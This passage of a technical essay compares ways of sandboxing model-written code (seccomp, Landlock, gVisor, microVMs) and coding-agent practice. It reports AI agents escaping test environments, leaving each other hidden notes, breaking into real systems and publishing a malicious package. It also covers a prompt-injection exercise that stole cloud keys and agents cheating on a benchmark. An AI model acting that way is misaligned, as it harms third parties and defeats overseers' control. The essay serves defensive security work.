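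The limit also applies to any other program the code starts. Anthropic says the network limits in the sandbox of its coding agent, Claude Code, cover all scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts. An import filter doesn't affect these because they run outside the interpreter it guards.

An outside boundary also works without any check on whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read a file of cloud-service keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing about the request looked wrong, because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would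 have stopped this.

### Limits in the host's kernel

Seccomp, a commonly used Linux mechanism, filters system calls. A process installs a small filter program in the kernel and can't remove it afterward. The filter runs at every later system call and can allow the call, refuse it or kill the process. But the filter receives only numbers. It gets the memory address of a file's name and can't read the name stored there, so it can stop a process from opening any file but can't allow `sales.csv` and refuse `passwords.txt`.

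A newer form of seccomp hands the decision to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the name from memory. If the supervisor lets the request continue, the kernel reads the name again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that avoids this problem for network connections. Its supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself. For file names, Sandlock leaves the decision to Landlock.

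Landlock lets a process give up access to everything except the folders it lists. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) describes the goal as restricting "ambient rights", which is close to what capability researchers call ambient authority. A process can use Landlock without administrator rights, and according to CS50's *Landlock*, a copy of the manual page, the limits also apply to any child processes it creates later. The kernel applies the rule to the file it has found, so changing the name afterwards doesn't bypass the limits. Later versions added rules for network ports and for some communication between processes. Sandlock requires these rules, so it needs Linux 6.12 or newer, and it fails to start on an older kernel instead of running with weaker limits.

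A Linux namespace, which is separate from Python's namespaces, gives a process its own view of part of the system. If the process's view of the disk contains only the interpreter, its libraries and `sales.csv`, it has no path to `passwords.txt`. A process in an empty network namespace has no connection to use. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that sets up these views, usually without administrator rights, and starts the program inside them.

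On a Mac, Seatbelt does a similar job. The developer writes a profile of rules about files, the network and other resources, and the macOS kernel enforces it. *Agent Sandboxing*, an announcement from the code editor company Cursor, notes that Chrome and Apple's own applications also use Seatbelt.

A container combines several of these mechanisms. It has its own namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. It also has an image, a prepared set of files for the program to use.

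With all of these, the confined process still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let it escape. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not defend against kernel vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel is also written mostly in C and is far larger than CPython, so one might ask what a developer gains by relying on the kernel instead.

I think the developer gains quite a lot from isolating the code from outside, for three reasons. First, the kernel keeps its checks in memory that the processor stops ordinary processes from touching, whereas a guard in Python shares memory with the code it is guarding against. Second, the kernel has a limited number of entry points. Linux has fewer than 400 system calls on an ordinary PC, while a Python interpreter holds many thousands of objects linked to one another. Third, the kernel's developers intend the boundary to hold and treat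 a way through it as a security flaw, while CPython's developers have never promised any boundary inside a process.

### Giving the process something else to talk to

The other approach is to keep the process away from the host's kernel as far as possible and have something else answer its requests.

PyPy's sandbox does this for Python alone. It uses a special build of the interpreter that makes no system calls except to read its input and write its output. When the program opens `sales.csv`, the interpreter writes out the name of the operation and its arguments, then waits. A controller in another process reads the request and can reply with the real file, an invented one or an error. The file descriptor it returns is a number it made up. The demonstration version shows the program a virtual set of folders, so the program can't find `passwords.txt` unless someone has put it in them.

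A developer who uses this design has to trust the controller and PyPy's generated C code. The operating system doesn't enforce the sandbox, so an attacker who ran machine code inside the sandboxed process would have the same rights as any ordinary process. A seccomp filter that allowed little besides reading and writing would be a natural addition. But PyPy's documentation describes this version as old and unmaintained. Its developers tested it with the Python 2 interpreter, and most built-in modules don't work in it.

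gVisor, from Google, applies a similar idea to Linux programs in general. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* describes its two parts, the Sentry and the Gofer. The Sentry is an ordinary program that behaves like a Linux kernel, and it answers the confined process's system calls. The Gofer passes requests for files on to the host. An attacker who found a bug in the host's handling of some system call usually couldn't exercise it directly, because the call would go to the Sentry. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this as weaker than a full virtual machine, because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. It also can't run every program that Docker can, because the Sentry lacks some system calls.

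A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Processor features let this guest kernel run as if it had the machine to itself. When the Python process calls `openat`, the guest kernel looks for the file on a virtual disk that has never held Alice's passwords. An attacker who took over the guest kernel would still have to break the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that supplies the virtual disk and network. So the developer trusts the monitor, the processor and the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines.

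Prasakis (2026) reports in *SideKernel* that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run customers' code in microVMs, using a monitor called Firecracker. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers but doesn't claim they are stronger than Seatbelt, since that comparison depends on which attacks are considered. Wang and Zheng, who built a lighter alternative, also recommend a microVM when mutually hostile customers share a machine.

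### How much slower is it?

The table combines Pydantic's Docker timing with the figures in *Sandlock*. Wang and Zheng measured only Sandlock and Docker, on one laptop-class machine, and gave rounded figures for the rest without describing a test. Firejail is a launcher similar to Bubblewrap, and Redis is a database that handles many small requests.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Start-up | Cost while running |
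|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp, as in Sandlock | Kernel and permitted files | About 6 ms | None measurable on Redis |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail | Kernel and permitted files | About 30 ms | No figure |
| Seatbelt | macOS kernel and permitted files | No figure | No figure |
| Docker container | Kernel and any shared folders | 195 ms in Pydantic's test, about 260 ms in Wang and Zheng's | 24% fewer Redis requests a second |
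| gVisor | Kernel, mostly by way of the Sentry | About 200 ms | Slower system calls |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware, monitor and virtual-machine support in the kernel | About 100 ms | No figure |

Isolation itself seems to add little delay. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier work which found that isolation in the kernel adds minimal delay. Most of Docker's start-up time goes on preparing the image and the container around the process. Virtual machines aren't necessarily slower, if the rounded figure for Firecracker is about right. However, Kata Containers, which put each container in its own small virtual machine, take longer to start than Docker.

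The Redis result for Docker shouldn't be taken as a general slowdown, because the same review of earlier work describes containers as running at close to normal speed, with the overhead concentrated in work that reads and writes a lot of data. Sandlock also adds overhead in some settings. If its supervisor has to check every network message, a short exchange between two local programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay is negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for a language model to reply.

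Start-up time matters mainly if every snippet gets a new enclosure. For 200 snippets, Docker would add 52 seconds, at 260 milliseconds each, and Sandlock would add about one second. A developer can avoid most of this delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but then a bad snippet can leave altered files for the next one.

### What real Python needs from the kernel

A seccomp-style filter has to allow every system call that the program inside it needs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox that checks solutions to programming-contest problems and is used in training models to write code. The sandbox keeps an allow-list of system calls for each language and kills any program that makes another call. The list for C and C++ has 78 entries, while the list for Python has 312 because the interpreter needs more.

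Contest solutions do much the same thing in either language. They read input, compute, and print an answer, so the fourfold difference comes mostly from running a full interpreter. The Python list probably allows more than a typical solution uses, since whoever writes such a list would rather allow too much than have correct answers fail. Still, it permits most of Linux's system calls, and each one runs kernel code that an attacker inside the sandbox can reach.

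A filter that permits so much can't block most unwanted actions, so Fu and colleagues add other limits. The program runs under an account with few rights, in a network namespace with no connections, and can write only to its working folder. Its processor time, memory and the size of any file it creates are also limited. If the program tried to open `passwords.txt`, the filter would presumably allow the call, since Python has to open its own library files, and another layer would have to stop it. Checking solutions to 8,234 problems took 902 seconds with this setup, compared with 1,006 seconds with Firejail.

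gVisor and microVMs reduce this exposure without shortening the list. Python can make all 312 calls if it likes, but the Sentry or the guest kernel deals with them.

Even an allow-list of 312 system calls is easier to maintain than a guard inside Python. The kernel's developers try hard not to change what existing calls do, because that would break ordinary programs. The list also blocks new calls until somebody adds them. RestrictedPython likewise refuses new syntax by default, but new Python features got past it by reusing old syntax.

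### What coding agents do now

Developers of coding agents haven't settled on isolation as a standard feature. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven such agents as it stood in July 2026.

| Isolation | Agents | How they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands | Codex and Gemini CLI use Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or restricted Windows processes, and Gemini CLI can also use containers; OpenHands runs in containers or remote workspaces |
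| Optional, or dependent on where the user runs the agent | Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi | Claude Code has a sandbox the user can switch on; the other three can use containers or add-ons |
| None | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | Permission rules, approval prompts or similar checks |

Built-in isolation is not always on by default. If the user changes nothing, at least six of the eleven run commands with no operating-system isolation: the four in the last row, plus Claude Code and Pi.

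OpenAI's Codex has the most elaborate arrangement. On Linux it makes the whole disk read-only except for the project folder, and cuts off the network. A few folders inside the project also stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's own settings. Gemini CLI also removes environment variables whose names suggest passwords or keys before it runs a command, which protects some of the data the command would otherwise inherit.

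Hermes has no operating-system isolation of its own, even though it is a large project with about 642,000 lines of code. On the user's machine, it undoes common disguises in the text of each shell command, then compares the text with 47 dangerous patterns. It always blocks a dozen of the worst. Like the Python checkers described earlier, this is a deny-list applied to text. It can't do much about a command that runs a Python file, because any harmful code is in the file. Wang and Zheng also let Sandlock's users watch for particular commands, but only as a warning sign, since an attacker can rename a tool or write a new one. Hermes skips its pattern checks when it runs inside a container.

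Pi's developers deliberately left out isolation, arguing in its documentation that a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is fair given the failed attempts to restrict Python from inside, but it leaves users with no boundary unless they add one.

Outside the study, the code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web requests by default, and the default rules stop the agent from writing outside the project or using the network. Claude Code's sandbox has similar rules. Anthropic says its sandbox allows reads, and Zed's summary of its default rules mentions only writing and the network, so a program in either product could probably read `passwords.txt` if the user kept the defaults. Landlock or a namespace could easily block such reads, but compilers and libraries are scattered across the disk, so a strict list of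 readable folders would break many ordinary commands.

Blocking the network makes a file harder to steal once a program has read it. But whatever the program prints goes back to the model, which may have other tools that can send it out. To deal with this, Sandlock lets a developer split a task into stages. The stage that reads private files has no network access, and the stage with network access receives only what the previous stage sends through a pipe. The developer still has to decide what may go through the pipe, because Sandlock limits what each stage can do but doesn't check the data.

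### Asking the user instead

Many agents without isolation ask for approval before they run a command. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of those commands may have been harmless, but when Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

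Users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. About half of active users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or another interpreter. Anthropic rightly regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can do whatever the user can.

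Isolation lets an agent run more commands without asking for approval. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval prompts fell by 84%, because commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits no longer needed them. Cursor's developers had the same aim when they chose to run commands automatically in a sandbox with no network instead of building an extremely detailed allow-list.

It is harder to say how many people use a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 (38.2%) were using one, 7 had stopped and 35 had never started. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey was informal, the respondents were Prasakis's own contacts and fellow students, and a third of them worked in security, so the share among all users may well be lower. It could also be higher, because some people may be using an agent's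 built-in sandbox without knowing it.

### The drawbacks

Each operating system has its own sandboxing mechanisms. Landlock and seccomp exist only on Linux and Seatbelt only on Apple's systems, so a developer who wants to support all users has to write the same policy several times and test each version. Barbaste and colleagues count this among the features that take the most code in the agents they studied. On Windows, Zed avoids part of this work by using Microsoft's Linux layer, but it offers no sandbox for Windows shells outside that layer. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may need privileges or kernel features that are missing inside a container, and may then fall back silently.

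Setting up a sandbox takes work. Of the 33 current and former users in Prasakis's survey, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 had to recreate their tools and logins, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

Virtual machines also cause problems. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes stays inside. Companies also found that the security software they use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now collect logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not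 the same as live monitoring.

The boundary also makes it harder to share objects, since another process needs its own copy of the sales table. Most coding agents share a folder instead, which is simple but exposes everything in the folder to the code. Claude Cowork offers read-only access, full access, and a middle setting in which the agent can write but not delete. Both settings that allow writing would still let a program replace every sales figure in a file with zero, because the kernel checks only whether the program may write to the file.

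Somebody also has to write the policy. In 2014 Stinner objected that PyPy's sandbox only moved the complexity into a policy "which is very hard to write", although he admitted he had never looked at the sandbox. Coghlan replied that other sandboxes that refuse everything by default work the same way. For example, a policy for computing the sales average with pandas must allow access to `sales.csv`, the interpreter, dozens of library files and perhaps a temporary folder. If an entry is missing, the only sign may be an obscure error halfway through the run.

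Agents make this harder because nobody knows in advance what they will need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The survey had pointed to usability problems as a barrier to adopting sandboxes, so Prasakis decided against refusing everything by default in SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs.

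When the agent in Zed runs into a limit, it can ask the user for more access and give a reason. But it can't ask for write access to the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps its records. That folder can contain hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically. A hook written by the agent would later run outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights.

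## Where does outside isolation fail, and what are filters then for?

Model-written code got past outside boundaries several times in 2026, including boundaries set up by security specialists. In most cases, someone had left an opening in the boundary, by mistake or on purpose. In a few, the kernel, the virtual machine or a network filter had a flaw.

### Test environments with a way out

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually on simulated networks. In its first disclosure of the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to get online. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds*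 (2026) reports eight or nine new flaws, citing Hugging Face's reconstruction.

OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, but by 12 May agents in a training run were leaving each other notes in the package service, and two weeks later one reached the internet. In early July the security team blocked one route and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was finished, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

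Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models did not have to break any isolation, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, so it mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a similar mistake at Irregular that led an OpenAI model to break into a real website.

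The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt listed the systems that were off limits, but not what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

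### Network rules that let data out

Blocking all network access is easier than allowing only some destinations. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in microVMs behind a firewall on the host. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a way for code inside a microVM to get data to an unapproved server without contacting that server directly. The code did not break out of the virtual machine. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and said Vercel didn't yet know how to fix it.

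Two months earlier, Tuttle (2026) had written for Vercel, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that code inside the sandbox could not bypass this firewall. Tuttle also warned, more accurately, that untrusted code needs only one network path that the designers failed to account for.

Anthropic's sandbox tool had a simpler fault. It didn't properly enforce the network limit when the policy listed no permitted sites, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. A developer who left the list empty to block every site could therefore have left the network open. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

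### Flaws in kernels and virtual machines

Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits asked an agent running on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of an ordinary Linux virtual machine and read a file on the host. CyberInsider reports that the agent worked by itself for hours. It escaped, and did so again after each of two rounds of updates.

SC Media reports that the first escape used one flaw, which was already public, and the second used a public flaw and one without a CVE. The third used three unknown flaws and a fourth whose fix had apparently not yet reached the host's version of Linux. Trail of Bits recommends specialised systems such as Firecracker for agents this capable. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment in the tests, but vulnerabilities remained.

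Firecracker also depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines. On 3 October Vercel's chief executive confirmed that a researcher had found a new flaw in KVM through the company's bounty programme, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The researcher said he had taken full control of the host from inside a virtual machine.

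### How do these failures compare with the in-language ones?

| Failure | Effort | Distinct flaws | What the fix removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| safelite, first break, 2009 | One programmer, 62 minutes | One | One route |
| pysandbox, 2013 | A public challenge, under a day | Two | One route each |
| n8n's Python task runner, 2026 | Not recorded | Six advisories in about five months | Separate fixes, followed by new escapes |
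| Open connection at Irregular, 2026 | None | None, only a wrong setting | All direct internet access, if the connection is closed |
| OpenAI's test environment, 2026 | Many agents over several weeks | Eight or nine | One route in early July; later changes aim at the whole class |
| Trail of Bits' virtual machine, 2026 | One agent, hours of work | One, then two, then four | The reported flaws each time |
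| Vercel's network filter, 2026 | Not reported | One | No fix by 13 October |

If an escape needs four flaws at once, fixing any one of them stops it. By contrast, a single flaw was enough to defeat safelite, and either of pysandbox's last two flaws would have been enough on its own.

But patching a virtual machine can also leave other flaws to exploit. Each of Dinaburg's updates closed the flaws the agent had just used, and the agent found others. Most fixes that eliminate a whole class of problems work by removing a feature or component. A sandbox with no network connection can't leak through a faulty network filter, and a smaller virtual machine monitor avoids the bugs in the components it leaves out. Python's developers have much less freedom to remove features.

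The comparison of effort is unfair to outside isolation, because safelite's attackers were volunteers in 2009, while the agents of 2026 were highly capable at hacking and could keep going for hours. The same agents would presumably get out of safelite in minutes. The first host in Dinaburg's test was also missing a fix for a known flaw, so that escape is weak evidence about a well-maintained machine. The flaw counts come from different kinds of sources, and failed escape attempts are rarely reported.

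Prizes give another rough measure. Pydantic paid $5,000 for the first escape from Monty, and the payout for the KVM flaw was reportedly $50,000, the top of Vercel's range. But companies set these amounts in advance, and they partly reflect the damage an escape could do. An escape from a Python guard usually gives an attacker the rights of one process, while an escape from a virtual machine may expose other customers on the same host.

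### Permitted access and code that runs later

A boundary limits what a program can reach, but can't distinguish proper use of that access from misuse. An agent allowed to post the sales average to a company chat may also be able to post a false average or a link to a malicious site. Once the UK institute had given its agents internet access, no isolation mechanism could have distinguished downloading a tool from registering accounts with outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered such accounts.

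Code can also do damage on systems outside the sandbox that the agent never contacts. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI, the public registry for Python libraries. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model did not reach these systems and had no information about them. They downloaded the package as part of their normal operation. A list of systems the agent may contact would help here only if it excluded places where the agent can publish.

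The same thing can happen on one laptop with no internet connection. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes July research by the company Pillar Security in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. Fadilpašić (2026) covers the same research in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. It can happen even more simply, without a flaw in any program, if Alice copies the ten lines that average her sales figures into her own script and runs them with all her rights.

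### Giving the code less to misuse

The usual remedy, which security engineers call least authority, is to give a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. For the sales average, that means no network access, no passwords and no write access to the original file.

Some tasks need a password or key, for example to fetch the figures from an online service. The host can keep the key outside the sandbox and add it to each approved request on its way out. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes such an arrangement, in which the key never enters the sandbox, so the code inside can't copy it. The code can still use the key's rights through approved requests, so the key should have few rights, perhaps only the right to read one table.

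A sandbox should start with no network access. Vercel's product starts with full access unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. A program that needs extra libraries can have network access during set-up and lose it before any model-written code runs. Cloudflare (2026) lets developers change network rules this way without restarting the sandbox.

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes only what a bad program left inside it. OpenAI's agents left their notes in a package service that many sandboxes shared, so deleting one sandbox would not have removed them. Rebuilding the service cleared the notes as a side effect, but the agents soon found a new way to leave messages there.

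Updates matter because attackers try known flaws first, as Dinaburg's agent did. Cloud companies can install updates for their customers. By early November, Vercel had finished installing the fix for one Linux kernel flaw, according to its *Security Bulletins*. Updates can't help against flaws that nobody has reported, and a fix always takes some time to reach a particular machine.

The last step is to check results before they leave. For the sales average, the host can refuse any output except one number below a million with two decimal places. That leaves 100 million possible answers, or about 27 bits per run, so a program that had obtained a 128-bit key would need five runs to send it out disguised as averages. Checking is much harder if the result is code, because the host again faces all the difficulties of judging a program from its text. The host can at least block changes to files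 that other programs run automatically, as Zed does with Git's folder.

### What filters and instructions can do behind a boundary

With a boundary in place, a filter no longer has to stop every attack, and it can do some smaller jobs well.

A filter can catch accidents early. If a model imports a library for web requests in a sandbox with no network, an import filter can report the problem immediately. Without the filter, the program might process a large table for ten minutes and then fail with an obscure message about a host name, and the model may then try other web libraries. A good refusal message includes what the model can use instead, such as "There is no network here. The figures are in `sales.csv`." SeqMaestro withholds such messages, which is safer if the filter is the only protection. But they reveal little if the network is closed regardless of the filter.

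A filter can also reveal attempts to get around the restrictions. An ordinary sales program does not need to inspect the interpreter's stack frames, so an attempt deserves attention even if it fails. These alarms are useful only if harmless programs rarely trigger them. Suppose 100 programs in a million are hostile, and a filter flags 90% of hostile programs and 1% of harmless ones. It flags 90 hostile programs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If it flags only one harmless program in 10,000, nearly half the alarms are real. A developer should therefore return a forbidden import to the model as an ordinary error, and reserve alarms for things harmless code almost never does.

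Somebody also has to act on the alarm. One of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. OpenAI now expects people responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Instructions reduce how often a model tests the boundary. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the two together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

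Anthropic's case also shows that a false instruction can be worse than none. Claude dismissed signs that its targets were real because it had been told that it had no internet access. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Instructions should describe the actual boundary, so someone has to check it before writing them.

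### A guard for what the kernel can't see

Some rules concern only what a program computes, and a guard inside Python can help enforce them in a way that no outside boundary can. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether language models can understand and repair other neural networks by studying their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Some tasks forbid the agent to run the network, and others allow a small number of runs. Training the network is never allowed, because the agent could then find an answer by trial and error.

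The operating system can't enforce this rule because multiplying numbers needs no system call. A cap on the total amount of arithmetic wouldn't work either, since some permitted kinds of analysis need more arithmetic than running the network does. Marasini and colleagues therefore divide the work:

- An outside sandbox built with Bubblewrap limits the agent's files and network.
- A guard inside Python records calculations on the weights and looks for the pattern of a network being run or trained.
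- An audit afterwards checks the records for 28 kinds of warning sign, including attempts to avoid the guard. If it finds one, the run scores zero until a person has reviewed it.

This is a sensible place for an in-language guard. An agent that bypasses the guard gets a score it didn't earn, but still can't read the host's files.

The researchers tried 29 scripted ways of cheating. The audit flagged 28, and the outside sandbox blocked the other. The audit flagged none of 30 honest scripts, each run three times. The repeats add little because every script behaved identically each time, and 30 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The researchers wrote both the cheats and the audit, so a model might well find a method they didn't think of.

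In the real tests, the audit quarantined 39 of 312 runs, or 12.5%. The share ranged from one run in 77 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 13 in 42 for DeepSeek v4-flash. Nobody had reviewed the quarantined runs when the paper came out, so it isn't known how many involved cheating. Quarantined runs count as failures even when they are honest, so any false alarms also affect the results.

### Do extra layers create false confidence?

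One objection to filters is that they may make developers feel safe enough to skip outside isolation. Hugging Face's reference page described its evaluator as suitable for untrusted code long after people had escaped from it, and some readers presumably believed this.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that outside boundaries cause false confidence too. Anthropic ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and believed the environment was sealed. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI also ran its tests without its monitors of models' written reasoning. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

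Suppose a boundary fails in one run in 10,000 and a monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, a failure goes unnoticed in one run in a million. If the developer switches the monitor off because the boundary seems strong, the rate rises to one in 10,000. Running several layers protects a developer who trusts one of them too much, but that same trust may lead the developer to switch the others off.

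Some layers of defence also shouldn't count towards the boundary. BTW Media argues that one of these is a model's ability to notice that its target is real, and that every model should meet an enforced refusal whatever it believes. That seems right, since three models in similar situations reacted in three different ways. The newest Claude model in Anthropic's incidents stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and continued.

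A developer can avoid false confidence by choosing the boundary as if the filter accepted every program and the model ignored every instruction. If running the code would be unacceptable under those assumptions, the boundary is too weak or the code has too much access. If it would be acceptable, the filter can be fairly lenient, and the developer can drop any rule that mostly blocks harmless programs.
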